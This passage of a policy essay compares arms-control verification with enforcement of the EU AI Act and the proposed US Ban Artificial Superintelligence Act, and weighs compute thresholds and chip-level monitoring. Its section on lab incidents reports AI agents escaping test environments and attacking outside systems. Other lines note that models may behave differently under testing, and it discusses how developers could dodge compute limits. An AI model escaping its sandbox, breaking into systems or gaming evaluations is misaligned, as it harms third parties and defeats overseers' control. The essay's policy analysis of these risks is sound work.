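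Coe and Vaynman think this conflict between transparency and security is the main reason for the rarity of arms control. In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the other state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. The agreement creates a benefit S that the cheat would lose. Cheating costs k, and success is worth G more than being caught. If future gains count almost as much as present ones, an agreement can deter cheating only if:

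(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k

If λ is 0.2, S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1, the chance of detection must be at least 37.5 percent. If G, the gain from successful cheating, rises to 40, the minimum rises to 62.5 percent.

The model also has an upper limit on monitoring, because inspectors may learn things that would help their government attack. Suppose any monitoring with more than a 50 percent chance of detection would reveal so much that the watching state would prefer to attack. The first agreement is then possible but the second is not, even though both states would be better off with the second. Coe and Vaynman treat the expense of inspections as negligible compared with the cost of arming or war. The drawback of monitoring in their model is the information the inspected state gives away.

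Their clearest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors looking for banned weapons wanted to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that hid his weapons programmes. But he lived in the palaces, the same office protected him, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspectors even though it no longer had the weapons. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it still had them, and the United States invaded in 2003.

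Between the world wars, Britain likewise resisted inspections of its forces, partly because inspectors would have seen how little war material it had. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies and reporters could count in the shipyards.

Coe and Vaynman document these fears from government records, and the arms races they study account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. But they cannot show that governments would have reached agreements without these fears. A government that does not want a limit can also use secrecy as an excuse to refuse inspections.

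### Which technologies states can limit

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make this conflict worse. They argue that it depends on integration and distinguishability, which here means how easily military uses can be told apart from civilian ones. Distinguishability depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. Integration depends partly on cost, because cheap technologies spread more widely. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and their inspections reveal more about other things when the technology is highly integrated.

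Vaynman and Volpe applied these ideas to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, from firearms to cyber weapons. Some technologies changed over time, so the data set has 29 episodes.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Main obstacle to agreement | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Few obstacles | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 |
| Low | Low | Detecting breaches | 6 | Nuclear technology |
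| High | High | Exposing other secrets | 16 | Warships |
| Low | High | Both | 5 | Satellites since 1970 |

Countries can agree to limit a technology even when its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, as they did with nuclear technology. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept international inspections. These members could tolerate inspections because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks, aircraft or other forces. West German officials worried that inspectors might steal industrial secrets, but their concern was about nuclear technology rather than the country's wider defences.

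By the 1970s, satellites had neither advantage. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States could not prove that the shuttle was harmless. Inspections might have resolved some of these doubts, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about other American space systems.

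States reached agreements on almost none of the technologies in this last group, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". They expect military AI to fall into it too, and suggest that states may do better to regulate how others use such technologies than whether they possess them.

The findings fit the theory well, but they do not measure how much technology matters compared with politics. Vaynman and Volpe assume that other causes are equal, which they seldom are. They also score each technology high or low by judging historical evidence, and other scholars might score some of them differently. Only two episodes fall into the most favourable group. The one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, counts as support for the theory because nobody could verify it properly, so a treaty signed where the theory predicts none does not necessarily refute it. Vaynman and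 Volpe add in their appendix that the role of technology is hard to isolate when victors impose limits on a defeated country.

Vaynman's two papers also differ on why talks on freezing missile numbers failed in the 1960s but SALT I succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that military missiles had become easier to tell from space rockets, because the missiles had moved into silos while space rockets still used large launch pads above ground. Both changes happened at about the same time, and either could have made the limit easier to verify.

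The 9M729 shows another limit of the theory. Vaynman and Volpe rate cruise missiles as highly distinguishable because they are easy to tell from civilian technology. But the INF Treaty required observers to distinguish one military missile from another, and they could not determine from the 9M729's canister whether the missile was legal.

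## The EU AI Act: prohibited practices and required safeguards in one law

Like the 9M729 missile in its canister, software often can't be judged legal or illegal from the outside. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI and requires safeguards for others. The same courts review both kinds of rule and many of the same officials enforce them, so comparing them avoids some of the differences between, say, a car standard and a weapons treaty. The comparison is still not a controlled experiment, because lawmakers banned only practices that few companies would openly defend.

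### The ten bans

Article 5 of the Act has banned eight practices since 2 February 2025. The last two bans in the table took effect on 2 December 2026.

| Forbidden practice | What an investigator has to establish |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | That it distorted their choices and did, or was likely to do, significant harm |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | The same |
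| Scoring people on their behaviour or character | That the score led to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
| Predicting crimes from a person's profile | That the prediction rested on nothing else |
| Building face-recognition databases by mass scraping | How the maker collected the images |
| Inferring emotions at work or school | Where the system runs, and that its purpose is not medical or safety-related |
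| Inferring race, religion, politics or sexuality from biometric data | What the system infers about individuals |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | That no exception applies, such as a search for a missing person |
| Making realistic intimate images of real people without their consent | The lack of consent, and either the purpose or a lack of safeguards |
| Making child sexual abuse material | Either the purpose or a lack of safeguards |

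A company that breaches one of these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €15 million or 3 percent for most other breaches (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €1.4 billion for a banned practice and €600 million for a missing safeguard. For small firms, the lower of the two limits applies, so the developer of an app that earns €500,000 a year faces a fine of at most €35,000 under Article 5, although national criminal law may add to that.

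### The requirements and their dates

The Act treats some lawful uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and border control. Makers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep logs, write technical documentation, allow for human oversight and achieve "appropriate" accuracy and security. Most will assess their own compliance, much as American carmakers do. The Act also covers AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts, which often need an outside assessor.

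The Act places separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. They must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most capable models must also test them, protect them from theft, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this most capable group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

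Lawmakers changed several of the dates in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Rule | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines a year later | Unchanged |
| Labelling of AI output | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but older systems had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
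| Two new bans | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### What each side needed before it could start

A ban can start once people understand its terms. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published about 140 pages of guidance on the original bans on 4 February 2025, two days after they took effect. The guidance is not binding, and courts will have to settle the meaning of terms such as "significant harm". Even so, a company inferring its employees' emotions could read the law and stop the practice.

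The high-risk requirements needed much more preparation. Engineers can do little with a duty to be appropriately accurate until a technical standard defines it, and the European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. The European Parliament and Council postponed these duties, citing delays in the standards, the guidance and the creation of national authorities. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due in February 2026, and according to the law firm Paul Weiss they were still a draft that July.

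Outside assessors were another difficulty, so the amendments let bodies that already assess products under other EU laws also assess the AI in them for 18 months, even without separate designation under the AI Act. This arrangement ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for such products begin, so it will mainly help makers that seek assessment early.

The delay will also have effects after 2027, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit by then, it can go on selling identical ones. This gives makers a reason to launch before the deadline. Article 5 has no such exception, so a banned system is illegal however long it has been on sale.

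The Act's first bans took effect 34 months before its first high-risk duties will. But bans also need authorities to enforce them, and the shortage of authorities affected both the bans and the required safeguards. Governments had until August 2025, six months after the bans began, to name their authorities and set penalties, and many missed that deadline.

The Commission found a way to start on general-purpose models before standards were finished. Independent experts drafted a code of practice, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. The Commission can check signatories against the specific promises in the code, but it has to assess separately any company that refuses to sign and complies in some other way.

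### A ban that contains a safety mandate

The ban on intimate images targets "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. Other image generators can do this too unless their makers prevent it. Lawmakers did not want to ban all image generators, so they had to define which ones the ban covers.

A maker may not sell a system intended to produce such images without consent. Selling a system with another purpose is illegal only if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification, and the maker lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. For most image generators, the ban is in effect a safety mandate. The European Parliament and Council suggest safeguards such as removing material from the training data, training the system to refuse and filtering its output. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state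 of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

An inspector can test the safeguards by asking the system for a forbidden image, just as researchers placed test orders with DNA suppliers. The same method works for child sexual abuse material where national law gives the testers a defence. But the state of the art changes, so a system that passes one year may fail the next even if its software has not changed.

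Consent is harder to check because it isn't visible in the picture. Under the amendments, systems intended for intimate images are expected to include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. An inspector can examine the consent records, although they may have been forged.

Many nudification apps come from small developers, and a fine of €35,000 may not deter a developer who can reopen under another name. The companies that distribute the apps are much easier to find. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission has begun asking Google, Apple and Meta how people get such apps on their platforms.

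### The same program, lawful and unlawful

Suppose a call centre buys software that infers emotions from voices. Article 5 does not forbid using it to identify angry customers, though other rules apply. Using it to monitor employees' moods, however, is one of the most heavily fined breaches in the Act. Even with the complete program, an inspector could not tell which use was happening without seeing how the company had set it up, whose voices it analysed and what managers did with the results.

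The ban on manipulation is even harder to enforce. An investigator has to show that a technique materially distorted people's decisions and that significant harm resulted or was reasonably likely. A shopping assistant that praises expensive products may be manipulative, or it may just be advertising. Proving which it is could require internal messages, experiments on users and expert evidence about what people would otherwise have chosen.

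By comparison, the rule on marking AI output takes little investigation to enforce. The maker of an image generator must mark its output so that a machine can detect the mark. An inspector can open an account, generate a hundred images and run a detector on them, without asking why the maker built the system or what anyone did with it. The inspector may need the maker's own detector, and users may remove the marks later, but the inspector still doesn't have to prove anyone's intentions.

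This difference does not depend simply on whether a rule is a ban or a requirement. The ban on scraping faces can be fairly easy to enforce, because a company that sells a face search engine has to advertise it. The requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems will be hard to enforce, because an inspector must find out whether the employee who approves an AI's decisions ever really examines them. Most of the AI bans that Schwab and colleagues examined prohibit a use, and several of the bans in Article 5 also depend on a purpose or an effect.

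### Few Article 5 cases

Few Article 5 cases have become public, and no authority seems to have announced a fine. *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026), a notice from the Danish digital agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, reports that the agency has completed its first inspections for banned practices. One of the sectors it inspected was telemarketing, an obvious place to start because telemarketing firms record their employees' calls and can easily analyse their voices.

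The small number of cases could mean that companies are obeying. Some of the forbidden practices were already rare in Europe, and a fine of 7 percent of turnover gives a large company good reason to drop a doubtful feature. But the number could also be low because many authorities started late, and because people who have been manipulated or scored may not know it and so not complain. Banned systems are also harder to find than high-risk ones, most of which will be listed in an EU database that inspectors can use to decide whom to visit.

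Authorities can also use older laws. In September 2024 the Dutch data-protection regulator fined Clearview AI, an American company, €30.5 million for building a database of faces scraped from the internet, a practice that Article 5 now also bans. Clearview has no office in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. Clearview openly sold access to the database, so the breach was easy to find, but a larger fine under the AI Act would be no easier to collect.

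The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence of compliance. If several countries inspected randomly chosen employers and found almost no emotion-reading software, that would be much stronger evidence. The high-risk requirements do not yet apply, so they have no enforcement record to compare with the ban's.

### The first requests to model makers

Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models has moved faster. The AI Office, a part of the Commission that supervises a small number of large companies, enforces these rules. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, with additional questions for the makers of the most capable models (Mätzler, *Takeaways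 for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Dozens of companies received requests, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help with breaches that outsiders can't see. The July amendments gave it further powers over AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. It can enter the company's premises, copy records, question staff and demand access to the system. It can make a company that broke the rules pay for the investigation, which lowers the Office's cost of proving a breach. But its officials can only enter premises in the EU, and most of the leading developers do much of their research in the United States.

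### Agents that left their test environments

Incidents that the companies disclosed themselves were the first serious test of these powers. In July 2026 OpenAI said its AI agents, which can carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing passwords that it treated as allowed in the test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

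OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about their incidents, but the Office considered these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission has been asking the makers of the most advanced models about security, including whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of, about outside testing, and about the monitoring of how people use the models.

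In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. By 6 December it had announced no formal investigation, order or fine in either case.

Finding these incidents took the Commission very little effort because the companies disclosed them, but it can't count on companies to do so. In May 2026, OpenAI's models had escaped another test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes code for the Ruby programming language. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report the Act required. The duty to report was already in force at the time, but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

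### Does the Act cover a test?

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its maker places it on the market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reprints the scope clause, which covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. Some lawyers argue that, because both companies were running tests, the Commission has no power over what happened.

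The Commission reads the Act differently. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce serious risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting when its main training run begins. On that view, a company that later sells a model in Europe must have controlled its risks during development. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

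Both readings have support in the text. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market. A model that never goes on the market fits badly into such a law. But a duty to reduce the risk of losing control of a model would be much less useful if it began only at release, since the model can do damage earlier. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the companies did not intend to test their agents on other people's systems, and it is unclear whether an escape turns a laboratory test into a real-world one.

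The outcome may depend on which model the company was testing. If it was a version already released in Europe, the company would have trouble arguing that the test came before the model's release. If it was an unreleased version, the Commission would have to show that it was an earlier stage of a model it regulates. The company can prove which version it tested from its own records, while the Commission may have to ask.

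Even if the Commission wins that argument, it may struggle to find a suitable remedy. Its spokesman said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Those measures threaten a company's sales, and that threat worked against Volkswagen. But Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can say it has shut down the model and moved to another. He suggested that regulators might instead require companies to restrict models' internet access until they have fixed the safety problems. Such an order would address the tests, but the Commission would have to check conditions inside a laboratory, probably in California, rather than a product on sale in Europe.

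## Banning superintelligence: defining it and detecting a forbidden training run

American officials could enter a laboratory in California far more easily than the Commission could. They would have a lot to look for under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently forbid anyone in the United States to build or deploy superintelligence, which usually means AI that far surpasses human reasoning. It is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), but any similar ban would also have to define superintelligence and detect attempts to build it.

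### Four rules in one bill

The bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

A second ban covers "precursor" traits, those that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. According to Reason, they include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six traits, even for use inside the company that made it.

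The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. The temporary ban would then turn into a safety mandate.

| Rule | Trigger | What an enforcer would have to establish |
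|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Beating humans at most tasks, or being able to disempower humanity | How the system compares with people, or what it could do if it tried |
| Ban on precursors | Any one of six traits | That the system has the trait |
| Pause | Training with 10^25 or more operations | How much computing the developer used |
| Charter and approval | Building, selling or releasing advanced AI after the pause | Whether the company has permission |

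A person who broke the bans could spend up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, compares this with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and the loss of its charter. These penalties would threaten even the richest developers, but a court would probably want very strong proof before dissolving one of the country's largest companies.

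The ban on possession could also discourage testing, because a company that found a forbidden trait in its model would have produced evidence against itself. The sponsors want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so they evidently expect companies to correct some breaches. But companies would have little reason to report a trait unless the law clearly protected those that did.

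In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel has made a similar proposal. More than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

### Which humans, and at what?

The sponsors' summary of 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. OpenAI released a model called Astra the same day. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, or AI that equals human reasoning, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Under the September wording, a prosecutor might have cited his statement as evidence of a breach. According to news accounts,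 the bill as introduced covers only systems that exceed human performance, so his statement would be less useful as evidence.

In remarks quoted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar has also described superintelligence as AI so powerful that people can no longer control it or turn it off. This definition would require a different test, because a system could outperform people at most tasks and still shut down when told to.

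To compare a system with people, a tester has to choose the tasks and the people. A model may be far better than any mathematician at proving theorems and worse than a new employee at managing a warehouse. Whether it beats humans "in most domains" depends on how finely the tester divides each field. A regulator could settle this by publishing a fixed set of tests, but a developer could train a model to fall just short on them.

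The second half of the definition is even harder to apply, because nobody can safely let a system try to disempower humanity to find out whether it could. An enforcer would have to infer the answer from smaller tests of hacking, planning and persuasion. AI models can also behave differently when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did, but a model can do this without anyone having programmed it to.

### The case for acting early

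Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Miotti wrote *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If a system permanently escaped human control, punishing its developer would not undo the harm, so supporters of a ban want a legal limit that developers would reach before their systems become that dangerous.

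Supporters also doubt that developers will stop on their own. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each said they would halt or delay work on models they could not make safe. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had been doing in July. In August it said it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking ability, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for such ratings, according to Bilge's *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (2026), written with Miotti.

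This is a good reason not to rely on companies' promises. But it also raises doubts about a ban based on capabilities, because a regulator would have to notice abilities that the developer was slow to notice or could not rule out.

Some people who fear advanced AI also oppose the bill. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for an AI agency, thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, objects that the ban would be permanent and that the United States would adopt it alone.

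### Models that may already be illegal

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the precursor clause would outlaw models already in use. The best evidence for this is the sponsors' statement in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list. The criminal penalties would cover reckless breaches as well as intentional ones, so a company could not safely ignore signs that its model had a listed trait.

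The objection is strong against the precursor clause but weaker against the ban on superintelligence itself. Current models can deceive people and help with AI research, but that does not show they outperform people at most tasks. The sponsors may also want to stop some current models. If so, the clause is easy to apply but much broader than the bill's name suggests.

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would cover only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. This would drop traits such as deception, which many ordinary chatbots can display, but keep the one that the sponsors say today's models already have. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and that AI used in research accounted for most of the acceleration. Courts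 could reasonably disagree about whether this was "greatly" accelerating research. The word "automate" isn't qualified in this way, and the full bill never defines recursive self-improvement.

A narrower law could forbid developers from letting AI design and train its successor without human approval at each stage. That would leave ordinary coding assistants legal. But the finished model would look the same whether or not anyone had approved the work, so an inspector would need the company's logs and interviews with its staff. An employee could also approve every step without reading it. The EU's rule on human oversight has the same weakness. The narrower law would address much of the complaint about overreach, but it would make a breach harder to prove.

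### Nineteen days without two models

The US government has shown that it can take a model off the market quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the government's wider arrangements with AI companies as a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

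The withdrawal took effect at once because the models ran on computers that served Anthropic's customers over the internet, and the company could refuse their requests. The government knew which company to order and which products to name, so it did not need a definition of superintelligence. Any customer could check compliance by trying to use the models. Anthropic also stood to lose far more by defying the order than the nineteen days of sales it lost by obeying.

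Officials cannot send an order to a company if they do not know it is training a model, and a model trained in secret has no customers to notice its absence. An order like the one in June would also do little about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, just as prosecuting Zimmermann would not have recalled the copies of PGP already in circulation.

The withdrawal is also weak evidence of how well the government could enforce a general ban. Officials had already chosen two models and only had to get them switched off. Under the Sanders bill, they would first have to find every model that might qualify, including those that companies use only internally.

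### Counting operations instead of abilities

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, is much easier to define than intelligence. Developers often estimate it with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words the model learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the bill's threshold for the pause. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

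An inspector who held both finished models could count their parameters but not the tokens each was trained on. Enforcing a compute threshold therefore requires inspecting the training process, and outsiders' estimates are a poor substitute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models have typically been too high.

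Training leaves physical evidence because it requires chips and electricity. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that rate, each chip completes about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. A run of 10^25 operations then takes roughly 290,000 chip-days, or 3,200 chips working for 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, those chips would draw about 4.5 megawatts.

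The largest AI data centres draw hundreds of megawatts or more. Satellites can photograph them during construction, and the power company has to know about them. But a 4.5-megawatt site looks like many other data centres, and the developer could spread the work over several buildings or run fewer chips for longer. Even if an inspector finds the chips, training looks much like other computation from the outside, and this kind of low distinguishability makes arms agreements harder to verify.

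Within one country, records could fill some of these gaps. A regulator could require developers to declare every run above a threshold, cloud companies to report customers who rent thousands of chips, and chip sellers to report large buyers. A developer that hid a run would need its suppliers to lie too, or need chips the regulator didn't know about. As with synthetic DNA, there are far fewer important suppliers than possible users.

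A threshold also needs rules about what counts toward it. A developer might train a model to just below the limit, then continue training it under another name. Or it might use a larger model to generate the training data for a smaller one. If the regulator counts only the last stage, a developer could split a forbidden project into stages that are each lawful.

Sanders's earlier proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), is a March draft that would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. A large building site is about as easy to notice as an open liquor shop. But the moratorium would let existing data centres train new models, while blocking new ones that would have run only harmless services.

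### A line that moves every year

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer operations than that, so a limit at that level would miss them.

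The limit in the Sanders bill is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and would cover more of them. We can't tell how many from Kaplan's statement, because a model below 10^26 could be above or below 10^25. The pause would cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations but not an equally capable one trained with 9 × 10^24.

Even a well-chosen limit gets looser as developers find more efficient ways to train models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about a sixth as many next year. The table uses the same H100 chips and 90-day run as before.

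| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 540 | 750 kilowatts |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 90 | 125 kilowatts |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 15 | 21 kilowatts |

After three years, the equipment would fit in a small room and use about as much power as eight or nine electric kettles. By then, a developer staying just below 10^25 operations could train a model that would take about 2 × 10^27 today.

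The sixfold figure is uncertain, and progress could slow. Some improvements also work only in large training runs, so they may not help somebody with fifteen chips. But newer chips do more work than the H100, which would make the equipment smaller still.

A fixed limit would become less effective over time. A regulator could lower it by a factor of six each year to keep covering the same capability, but enforcement would become more expensive because the regulator would have to watch many more people. Few organisations can use 3,200 advanced chips for three months, while many university departments and small companies can get hold of fifteen.

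Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers run many experiments to find better methods, and each may be far below the threshold. A limit on a developer's total computing power could therefore slow its research even if a limit on single training runs did not. The total limit would also be easier to check, because an inspector could count chips without finding out what each had calculated.

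### Checking a rival's data centres

The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had paused too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar statement in February. President Trump, however, told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme" to control AI, and has described AI development as a race with China.

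Hassabis's condition depends on verification. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude that states could eventually use six largely independent layers of verification. The first is security features built into AI chips. A chip might record its work and sign the record with a secret key, so that an inspector could detect a false record. But the owner, holding the chip, might be able to extract the key. A country may also distrust security features designed by its rival.

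The second and third layers use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips. These could sample the data passing between chips or measure the chips' power use. During a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data in a regular pattern, which could distinguish the run from many small jobs. Inspectors could examine the devices without trusting the chip's designer, but the host country would worry about what else the devices recorded.

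The other three layers depend on people, for example through programmes that encourage whistleblowers. A large secret project needs engineers, and any of them might report it. The West learned much of what it knew about Biopreparat this way, when Pasechnik defected, but that was about fifteen years after the programme began. Employees who believe a rival is cheating may also think secrecy is their duty.

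Several imperfect layers can catch most violations if they fail for different reasons. If, for example, each of the six layers has an independent 50 percent chance of missing a forbidden run, the chance that they all miss it is one in 64, or less than 2 percent. But the first three work only on chips that the inspectors know about. A state that trains on undeclared chips avoids all three, and its chance of escape rises to one in eight.

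Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies do not yet exist or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. They also limit their analysis to development and deployment that uses thousands of advanced chips. A training run of 10^25 operations is large enough to fall within that limit today, but if efficiency improved sixfold by next year, the same capability would need only hundreds.

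Scher and Thiergart (2025) agree in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the best technical methods are not yet feasible, but they are more hopeful about what states could do in the meantime. They argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace those methods. For example, if chips cannot securely report what they are computing, a government can let foreign inspectors examine a data centre's equipment and records.

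That would make verification possible sooner, but it brings back the conflict that Coe and Vaynman identified. An inspector who can read a data centre's records may learn a company's training methods or see military work on the same machines. The technical methods are attractive largely because they might reveal less. If governments cannot wait for them, they have to accept either more exposure of this information or less certainty that the ban is being followed.

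Better monitoring technology may not settle the political argument either, and Daley argues in a history of the nuclear test ban talks that it can make agreement harder. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides agreed on the outline of a system to detect underground explosions. That autumn, American tests produced new seismic data suggesting that explosions would be harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. American negotiators then wanted the system reconsidered, which the Soviet Union saw as a retreat from the agreement.

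Similarly, a device that reliably detected AI training runs on 3,000 chips could draw attention to runs on 300. Each improvement in detection could help opponents describe more precisely what a cheat might still hide. Even with better sensors, governments would have to decide how large an undetected run they could tolerate.

### Limiting how well a model predicts text

OpenAI's leaders have proposed measuring the model itself. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested on 30 November 2026 that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their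 plan is a series of safety mandates, but each limit would act as a ban on any developer that could not show adequate safeguards.

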